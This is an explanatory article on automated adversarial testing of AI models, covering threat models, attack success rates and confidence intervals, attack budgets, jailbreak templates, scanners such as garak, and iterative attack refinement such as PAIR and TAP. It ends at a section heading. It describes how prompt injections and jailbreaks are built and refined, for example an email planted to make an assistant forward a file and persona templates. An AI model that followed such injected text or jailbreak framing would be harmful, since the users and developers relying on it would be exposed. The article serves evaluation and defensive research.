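# Automated adversarial evaluation of AI safety: generating attacks, deciding how often to renew them, and estimating confidence in the scores

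## What an automated adversarial evaluation is

An automated adversarial evaluation is a safety test in which software, usually another AI model, writes attacks on an AI system and counts how many succeed. Researchers also call this automated red teaming, after the military and computer security practice of having a "red team" play the enemy. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside firms run them to compare models. Companies that build products on a model run them to learn what a malicious user or web page could make the product do. Most of the systems tested run on large language models, which produce text and, in newer products, can also search the web, edit files and send email.

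### One attempt from start to finish

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages. The company wants to know whether a stranger's email to the user could make the assistant forward a private document. Its testers build a copy of the product with a mock inbox that contains a worthless file named test-file.txt. The *target* is the assistant, including its instructions and any filters around the model. The *goal* is one specific unsafe outcome, which here is that the assistant sends test-file.txt to an external address that the testers own.

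Before the evaluation runs, the testers write down a *threat model*, a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. In this case the attacker controls the body of one incoming email. It cannot edit the user's requests or the company's instructions to the assistant, because a stranger could not either. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model at OpenAI that works under a similar limit. The model may change either one piece of material that the target reads, such as an email or a search result, or a few unimportant files. Automatic checks reject any attack that goes further.

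The *attacker*, here a language model instructed to pursue the goal, writes an email. The testers' software places it in the inbox, and a simulated user asks the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant opens the messages, including the planted one. It may summarise that email like any other, warn the user about it, or forward the file. This whole sequence counts as one *attempt*, whatever the assistant does.

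A *judge* then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For this goal, the judge can be a few lines of code that look for the file and the address in the outgoing mail. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a study of chatbots that hold a secret, uses a similarly simple rule. The researchers hid a string of characters, the "flag", in each chatbot's instructions and counted an attack as successful only if the exact flag appeared in a reply. This rule requires no interpretation, but it counts a partial leak as a failed attack. When the goal is a harmful piece of writing, checking for a single string is not enough, so the judge is usually another language model or a person.

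If the email fails, the attacker can look at what the assistant did and write a different one. It has to stop when it reaches its *budget*, which testers may set in attempts, queries, computing time or money. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, centres its test on the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, when four leading models were tested under identical conditions, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. With a budget of ten dollars, an attacker might not have broken any of the four.

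Testers repeat this for every goal on their list. A *campaign* is one complete run of attack generation and judging against one version of the target.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The planted email is a *prompt injection*, which is text that an outsider places in material a model reads so that the model will follow the outsider's instructions. It can work because the model takes in the user's request and the email as one stream of text and has to infer which parts to obey. A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, for instance with a weapon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats: in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, who has done nothing wrong and may lose data or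 money.

Prompt injections and jailbreaks call for different tests. A prompt injection test needs a working environment with tools and files, but its goals can be harmless, since an assistant that forwards a worthless file because a stranger told it to would probably forward a valuable one. A jailbreak test needs only a conversation, but the judge has to rate how much real help a reply contains. Wallace and colleagues score jailbreaks by how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. They also discard attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply.

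Definitions of prompt injection vary somewhat. Wallace and colleagues also include chat messages in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, which they call "direct" prompt injection. Two published prompt injection rates may not be comparable if only one includes such cases.

### Fixed benchmarks and human red teams

A fixed benchmark is a list of questions written in advance and given to every model in the same form. It costs little to run, and two models' scores on it are directly comparable. It is weak as a security test because its questions don't change in response to the target's answers. If a model refuses question 12, the benchmark moves on to question 13, whereas a real attacker would rephrase question 12. Developers can also train on the questions, knowingly or not. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard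 Tracker*, keeps its benchmark items private for that reason. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a static test will also usually miss failures that occur only once in many thousands of conversations.

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to how the target behaves. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had first been reported with attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that change how the prompt is laid out, a benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The results cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr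 and colleagues largely kept each defence's original test procedure, but they are strong evidence against relying on stock attacks.

The gap is smaller on newer models but has not closed. OpenAI's researchers replayed prompt injections that people had written in a 2025 competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. When the researchers' attacking model wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario and could test drafts on the target first, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded.

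Human red teaming is also adaptive, and it predates automated attacks. People bring ideas that no program has been set up to look for, but they are slow and expensive, and their skill varies. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. The over 500 participants in their competition collectively beat every defence in its scenarios. OpenAI's attacking model has since found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did in the 2025 competition's scenarios. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that the model would not generate.

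Until 2022, testers mostly wrote their attacks by hand. That year Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model at DeepMind write questions for another, while a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged the offensive replies. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The researchers also trained the questioning model to provoke such replies, and in one version the share rose above 40%. People continued to write attacks by hand, and later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that people had made on models at Anthropic, another AI developer. Over the next few years, other researchers built attackers from general-purpose models with instructions to attack, from models trained on a few narrow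 goals, and from search programs that altered a prompt until it worked. In 2026 OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, on a far larger scale and across many kinds of task. Anthropic announced Anvil the same year, and Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, describe it as using the company's model Claude to search for jailbreaks autonomously.

### Samples, rates and confidence intervals

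Nobody can run every possible attack, so testers run a *sample* and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest. The usual measure in this field is the *attack success rate*, for which *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, successes divided by total test samples. The result depends on whether the total counts attempts or goals. If a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 20 goals and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. If each of those successes is on a different goal, the attacker has reached half of its goals, and the rate per goal is 50%. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.

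Gray Swan's figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. On chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports put that chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If attempts were independent and each had a 1.4% chance of success, fifty attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since similar attacks tend to fail together and a persistent attacker learns from each refusal, so the calculation only shows how much the chance of success depends on the number of attempts.

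A rate measured on a sample also depends partly on chance. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 300 harmful multiple-choice questions, written in Chinese by people and presented in seven formats. In the format where it did worst, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful help on 17 of the 300 questions (5.7%). Another 300 questions of the same kind might have produced 13 or 22. A *confidence interval* is a range around the measured rate that allows for this chance variation. The paper reports an interval of plus or minus 2.6 percentage points, or 3.1% to 8.3%.

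The "95%" in "95% interval" describes the method. If researchers repeated the whole test many times with fresh questions and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate, meaning the rate over an endless supply of questions of that kind. Larger samples give narrower intervals, but halving the width takes roughly four times as many questions.

Chen and colleagues also ran 300 Chinese questions written by another model, GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4's worst rate on those was 99.7%, plus or minus 0.7. The earlier interval is still valid for questions like the human-written ones, but it only accounts for chance variation in which of those questions were sampled, not for a change of author.

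### Three causes of a low attack success rate

If a campaign ends with an attack success rate of 2%, the target may be robust, the attacker may have been weak, or the judge may have missed successes. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Claude Sonnet 4's jump from 5.7% to 99.7% shows how much a weak set of attacks can miss, since the target did not change between the two runs. Chen and colleagues say the pattern fits the idea that stronger models write harder questions, but that differences in wording and directness may also have contributed. Tan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the same 1,125 basic requests and the same target, the open model Qwen3-8B, while an attacker rewrote the requests at successive stages of its training. The attack success rate rose from 21.84% to 67.75%, so a test with only the untrained attacker would have understated it by more than a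 factor of three.

A judge that overlooks successful attacks lowers the score, and this error is harder to notice. If an attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts and the judge recognises half of those successes, the reported rate will be 5%. In 2022, Perez and colleagues considered it worse for a classifier to miss a model's failures than to raise false alarms. People can review false alarms afterwards, but they won't see a success that the judge marked as a refusal unless they also read some of the attempts it marked as unsuccessful.

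The case for a robust target therefore rests mostly on ruling out the other two explanations. It helps to check whether the same attacker, with the same judge and budget, succeeds against other targets. GPT-5.6's figure of just under 4% passes this check, because the attacking model broke earlier OpenAI models more often in the same exercise. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from that same attacker, so some of the resistance may come from familiarity with that attacker's style. On harder tests that the developers had kept out of training, including the attacker's strongest prompt injections, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from a little over 50% to 89%. The choice of attacks accounts for much of the difference between these scores.

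### Reading a safety score

A *safety score* is any summary number offered as evidence of how well a target resists attack. A reader should ask what attacks were tried, how recently, and how uncertain the number is. One example is the safety index launched on 1 December 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is fairly specific about what was tried. Its index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under "common adversarial techniques". The results are evidence about familiar kinds of jailbreak, but only weak evidence about an attacker who spends a week on one model, and no evidence about whether an assistant would follow an instruction in an email to forward a file.

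How recent a score is depends on the age of the attacks and the version of the target. Artificial Analysis keeps its launch results in the article and puts current ones on a separate leaderboard, which accounts for the version. The age of the attacks needs a separate check, because a score published this month can use prompts from years ago. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers commonly tested new defences on old prompts that had worked against earlier models.

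To judge how uncertain a score is, the reader needs the number of attempts behind it and a confidence interval. With 300 attempts per model and success rates near 5%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of one percentage point between two models.

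## Choosing the goals, the attacker's access and the budget

An attack success rate depends heavily on decisions testers make before the first attack. They must choose what counts as a success, which goals to try, what the attacker can see and change, and how many times it may try. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, accordingly makes planning the first of its eight phases.

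### Writing the threat model

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as unsafe. The goal distribution describes the population of harmful requests that the test's goals are meant to represent. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

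For the email assistant, the goal distribution might cover all the private files that a stranger could want. The conditions should limit the attacker to one email and specify what the attacker learns after each attempt. A real stranger would usually see only whether the file arrived, so testers who show the attacker the assistant's full reply are simulating someone stronger, such as a criminal who practises on their own copy of the product.

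An evaluation has to specify both what the attacker can see and what it can change. A "black-box" attacker sees only the text that the model returns, while a "white-box" attacker can also inspect the model's internals. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, lists five places where an attack can act: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's main request, the tools, and follow-up messages. Someone typing into a consumer chatbot usually controls only their own messages, so a test that lets the attacker rewrite the standing instructions represents a customer who reaches the model through its programming interface.

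Where an attack enters the system can matter more than which model it targets. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 test results, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. A threat model for this product would need to specify the interface and safeguards as well as the model.

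### Finding the goals

Many testers start from a harm taxonomy, a list of harms sorted into categories, and write several goals for each entry. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) uses 7,826 goals in 10 categories and 55 subcategories. The subcategories range from 28 to 599 goals, so in a plain average over all goals the largest counts about 21 times as much as the smallest. Testers who want every kind of harm to count equally need the same number of goals for each kind or a weighted average.

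Goals can also come from a written policy, in which the developer has already stated what the model should not do, but turning the policy into goals is difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that other researchers had written from AI companies' usage policies. They checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something. Without any attack, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the full set of prompts. Running every goal unaltered is therefore an easy first check, since a high success rate may mean that the goals are harmless.

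Goals based on real incidents do not rely on a test author to imagine the harm. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) draws safety goals from AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Its software retrieves documented incidents, and a language model writes new prompts that keep the harm but change the wording. A prompt passes only if it belongs to the area under test, the incident record supports its label, and a judge model finds its quality adequate. A small panel of models responds to the candidate prompts, and the software uses the results to steer later rounds towards prompts that some models refuse and others answer.

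Deniz and colleagues compared the resulting safety ranking of models with one from an existing leaderboard of fixed tests. The two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.016, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the disagreement arose because the leaderboard averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670. The new prompts also showed that the share of safe responses in Google's Gemma 3 family fell from 93.8% in the smallest model to 85.5% in the largest, whereas the fixed tests had shown a gap of 1.1 percentage points.

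These percentages are better for ranking models than for estimating how often a model fails, because the selection step gives most weight to prompts that the models respond to differently. A prompt that every model refuses gets no points on that criterion. Incident records also leave out harms that nobody has yet caused or reported, so a test of new capabilities still needs a taxonomy.

### How instructions change what red-teamers find

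Once the goals are fixed, someone has to explain them to the attacker. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions in these exercises and methods differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, the range of harms named, and whether they gave examples or defined harm.

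The researchers then tested some of these differences. They took five real instruction texts, from Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An attacker generated 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all. The attacker, refinement method, settings and judge stayed the same. After removing failed responses, the researchers had 20,812 results.

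| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad harm / a narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of the instructions' level of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the success rate dropped from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the broad category of physical harm, but 5.3% when they named one severe harm. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to stronger refusals when a request mentions a well-guarded subject.

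The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers set these directly. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, and the researchers did not add or remove them independently, so something else in the texts may explain part of the difference. The main patterns recurred when a leading proprietary model served as attacker or target. In the statistical analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target.

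Two teams that test the same model with different instructions can therefore get different rates, so each should publish its instructions or at least describe them. Although the rate is lower with definitions, the judge still needs a definition of harm, even if the attacker works from a shorter text.

### Setting the budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget in target calls, counting each response the target generates as one call. Every black-box attack has to call the target, and testers can count the calls even when a company keeps secret how much computation its model uses. A limit on calls is also realistic, because companies restrict or suspend accounts that send repeated attacks.

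When He and colleagues re-ran 11 published attacks with up to 100 calls to the target model per goal, the ranking of the attacks depended on how many calls were allowed. On one small Llama model, a tree search directed by another language model had succeeded on 60.5% of goals after five calls, against 43.5% for a method that tries random variations of a prompt. After 100 calls, the random method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Plotting success against budget shows this crossover, which a single success rate would hide. Target calls leave out the attacker's own computation, so He and colleagues count calls to the attacking model separately.

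Testers can't reliably predict an attacker's success rate at a large budget from the rate at a small one. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test of Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. They are probably lower because scenarios differ in difficulty, so extra attempts mostly repeat failures on the hard ones.

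Trying different settings of an attack also uses budget. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the best single setting of an attack with all tested settings combined. Across two attack families and three targets, the combined settings succeeded on more of the prompts, by 18 to 33 percentage points.

### Three attack success rates

Suppose a test has 200 goals, in 10 categories of 20. The attacker makes 25 attempts at each goal, or 5,000 in total. The judge flags 65 successes, with one success on each of 15 goals and ten on each of 5 others. Eight of these 20 broken goals are in the same category. Testers can calculate three scores from these counts before correcting for the judge's mistakes.

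| Score | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | 65 / 5,000 | 1.3% |
| Share of goals broken in *k* attempts | Goals with at least one success in *k* attempts, divided by all goals | 20 / 200, with *k* = 25 | 10% |
| Rate in the worst category | The highest share of goals broken in any one category, with the same *k* | 8 / 20 | 40% |

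The rate per attempt estimates the chance of success for an attacker who picks a goal at random and tries once. In this test, five goals account for 50 of the 65 successes. If the developer fixed only those five, the rate would fall from 1.3% to 0.3%, but the share of goals broken would fall only from 10% to 7.5%.

The share of goals broken is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, and it has no meaning without *k*. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, give a formula for estimating the score at a smaller budget from the same data. For a goal with *c* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

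ASR@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaged over the 200 goals, this gives 1.3% for one attempt, 3.9% for five, 5.5% for ten and 10% for 25. The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable. If the attacker learns from each failure, its later attempts are not equivalent to its earlier ones, and Dinu and Zeba count the whole adaptive sequence as one trial.

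The worst-category rate shows where protection is weakest, which an average can hide. But it is the highest of ten figures, each based on only 20 goals, and chance alone will push one of them up. Categories may also differ in how hard their goals are, which Chouldechova and colleagues compare to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's in another. The unit also matters. In the example, the worst category's rate per attempt could be anywhere from 1.6% to 10.6%, depending on how many of the five frequently broken goals it contains.

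### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and both tests measure those quantities accurately. In practice, this usually means using the same goals, budget and success criterion in both tests.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published claim that a new attack on a Llama 2 model was far better than a rival, with a success rate of 89% against 31%. The original researchers had drawn 392 responses per goal for the new attack and selected the most promising, but had drawn only one for the rival. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

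They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model and sampled 50 responses to each at highly random settings. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. Most of the jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored below 60% on that model with a similar number of tries. The judges differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a new attack should have to beat simple repetition.

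A mismatch in the success criterion can be just as large. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models. An attack based on translation ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

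Matching all three is not always enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 50%, and one judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge tends to miss successes on one model and raise false alarms on the other, the measured rates can still be 46% and 60%. An exact match is not always necessary either. A fair test of toxic speech in English and French needs different prompts in each language but the same definition of toxicity. The tests must measure the same thing, and using identical procedures is only the simplest way to get close to that. Testers who keep a record of every attempt can sometimes recalculate a score to match someone else's definition, which is impossible from a published percentage alone.

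### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under four families of attack

Franco's study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), held much of this constant. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the same 7,826 goals, and later added Fable 5.1 for two of the four attack families. The attacker saw only the text the models returned. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

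| Attack family | One attempt consists of | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | A search that extends promising prompts and drops weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting | Up to 12 rounds of rewriting in each of 8 parallel streams | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | One reworded request, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | One request in a preset code or template | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

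Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded 50 times as often per attempt as fixed disguises. Part of that gap comes from budget, since one tree search attempt can use many prompts and a fixed disguise uses only one. Any overall average would also depend mainly on the mix of attack families. Fixed disguises made up 70% of the attempts against Opus 4.8, so pooling all the attempts would give a success rate of about 2.0%, less than a quarter of the rate for tree search. The results for repeated rewriting are weaker evidence than the rest, because those runs covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5.

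On the two families that all three models faced, Fable 5 had the lowest combined rate (2.72%), followed by Opus 4.8 (5.76%) and the newer Fable 5.1 (8.19%). Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of its higher rate. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came mostly from empty responses, which it returned to 44% of attempts across the two families, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), but persuasion succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%).

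The success criterion also affected these figures. The first version of the study, AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5 under the strongest attack. Under the later four-of-five rule, Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 would look worse if one or two votes were enough. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

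A worst-category score can rise simply because the testers divided the goals more finely. Fable 5.1's worst rate among the ten categories was 13.5%, for criminal and economic harm, on the two shared families. Among the 55 subcategories, its worst rate was 45.6%, for psychological manipulation.

### Comparing scores on leaderboards

Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* gives gold, silver and bronze to the models with the lowest scores. A ranking like this is meaningful only if the evaluators used the same goals, budget and scoring criterion for every model. Even then, the order may change with a different budget.

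FAR.AI's leaderboard matches attacks well across models. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. They call an attack "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the attempts in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Among the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 385 and 231 among the expert-guided ones. The two models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the share of attacks that were universal against Grok 4.5 rose from about 6% to 77% when experts chose the combinations. The researchers also fixed the attacks in advance, leaving methods that adapt to the target for a later edition.

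Comparisons between leaderboards are much less reliable, as three results for Fable 5 show. FAR.AI found no universal attack among its 1,500 attacks. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5*, a scorecard from a company that sells automated security scans, rates the model "Low Risk" based on a 0.65% success rate over 5,049 test attacks. Franco's tree search succeeded on 5.02% of its goals. All three results can be correct. FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a field, so an attack that succeeded on half the requests would not appear in its total. Franco's figure includes any goal on which an adaptive search succeeded once.

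## Generating attacks by prompting and search

Many methods generate attacks without training the attacker. They use stored text, a general-purpose model given instructions, or a search program that keeps the attacks that work. The simplest methods ignore the target's replies, while the more elaborate ones use each reply to choose the next attack.

### Templates and scanners

A template is a stored text with a gap for the request. A persona template, for example, includes an instruction to play a character with no rules. A transformation alters a finished prompt, such as by paraphrasing it or translating it into another language and back. A program combines every request with every template and transformation, sends each resulting prompt to the target and passes the replies to a judge. With 50 requests, ten templates and four transformations, this takes 2,000 calls to the target. The attacker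 only needs to be able to send text and read the replies.

Scanners package these steps into a tool that people can run without writing their own attacks. One is garak, an open-source program from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes its four main parts. A "probe" supplies the prompts for one kind of weakness, a "buff" transforms them, a "generator" connects to the target, and a "detector" judges the replies. One group of probes puts harmful requests into different grammatical tenses, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). garak now has more than 190 probes, which also cover problems such as data leakage and misinformation. Small teams can use it too. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces it to developers who want to test a chatbot on hardware they already own.

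Stored prompts have the same strengths and weaknesses as a fixed benchmark. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan makes an audit brittle, so their scanner also includes an attacking model that responds to the target's answers.

Templates also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks on 100 harmful goals with fixed query budgets, and compared each group of attacks with repeating the plain request. With five tries per goal, each of three persona templates succeeded on at least 95% of the goals against Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none succeeded on more than 1%, while the plain request succeeded on 7% and 5%, respectively. Luo and Han think safety training now covers the well-known personas. A scan that used only persona templates would have made these two models look safer than a scan that used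 only plain requests.

Templates that disguise the request as another task did much better. With 36 tries per goal, the strongest succeeded on 98% of the goals against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4. Another succeeded on 80% against GPT-4o and none against Claude Sonnet 4, so a scan needs several kinds of template. Neither model is current, and fixed disguises almost never worked against the newer Claude models in Franco's tests.

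### Asking a model to write test cases

Testers can also ask a language model for new prompts. They describe a goal or a category of harm, request perhaps a hundred prompts that might bring it about, remove near-duplicates and send the rest to the target. Each prompt takes about one call to the attacker and one to the target, and the method needs only text access. Some scanners work this way. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compares four and classes the test suites of two, PyRIT and Giskard, as based on language models.

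This method is weak because the attacker writes without seeing how the target responds. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lists results for ten older open models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Prompts that a model wrote in one go succeeded on an average of 35% of the requests, compared with 34% for the unaltered requests. The attacker also tends to repeat the same few ideas, a problem researchers call mode collapse, so a thousand such prompts may test only a handful of distinct attacks.

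One remedy is to build variety into the procedure. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote separate instructions for six categories of threat, so that each category started with its own prompts. A model then changed the wording, sentence structure or context of these prompts, and the program kept versions that exposed more of a weakness or differed enough from the existing ones. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, this produced 47 validated findings, compared with 12 from human experts, 18 from templates and 23 from AdvPrompter, another automated method, all with the same query budget. These counts depend on when testers treat two similar failures as separate findings. They are reasonable evidence that the method beat the alternatives on this model, but they don't show how many weaknesses the model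 has.

### Refining an attack with feedback

Iterative refinement gives the attacker the information that one-off prompts lack. The historical starting point is PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It repeats four steps for one goal:

1. The attacker, a language model that knows the goal, writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge scores the reply.
4. The attacker reads the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a revised prompt.

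The loop ends when the judge labels an attack successful or the budget runs out. Testers usually run several loops in parallel, because a single loop can keep trying variations of an approach that doesn't work. Each round requires calling all three models, but the attacker needs only text access to the target.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) came out later the same year. According to *One Word at a Time* (2026), PAIR refines a single line of prompts, while TAP explores several in parallel and drops the unpromising ones. If TAP keeps three prompts and writes four revisions of each, it has 12 candidates in the next round. To save calls to the target model, it first discards candidates that have drifted from the goal. It then sends the rest to the target and keeps the three with the highest scores.

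It is unclear whether PAIR or TAP is better. In HarmBench's figures for ten open models, TAP succeeded on 54% of the requests and PAIR on 48%. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US crimes, found the opposite on two small open models. PAIR drew very harmful replies from both models in every crime category, while TAP's scores on one of them, Gemma-2B, were mostly close to the baseline.

Testers should also compare refinement with plain repetition. Luo and Han allowed 80 queries per goal both for TAP and for repeating the unaltered request. On Vicuna, repetition had a 98% success rate, compared with 75% for TAP. TAP did better on GPT-4o (36% to 11%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (17% to 9%). Testers may therefore not need an attacker model to refine requests when the target is weakly defended.

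These rates do not hold for the newest models. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, attacks on the leading proprietary models had success rates near zero, so they left those models out of the main comparison. However, tree search still succeeded on some goals against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Franco's study.

Refinement works badly when the target's replies carry little information. A stock refusal gives the attacker few clues about what to change, and an empty reply, which Fable 5 often returned, gives none. The attacker can also soften the request until the target agrees to something harmless, so the judge has to compare the reply with the original goal. Each run pursues only one goal, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of goals.

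### Searching with the target's gradients

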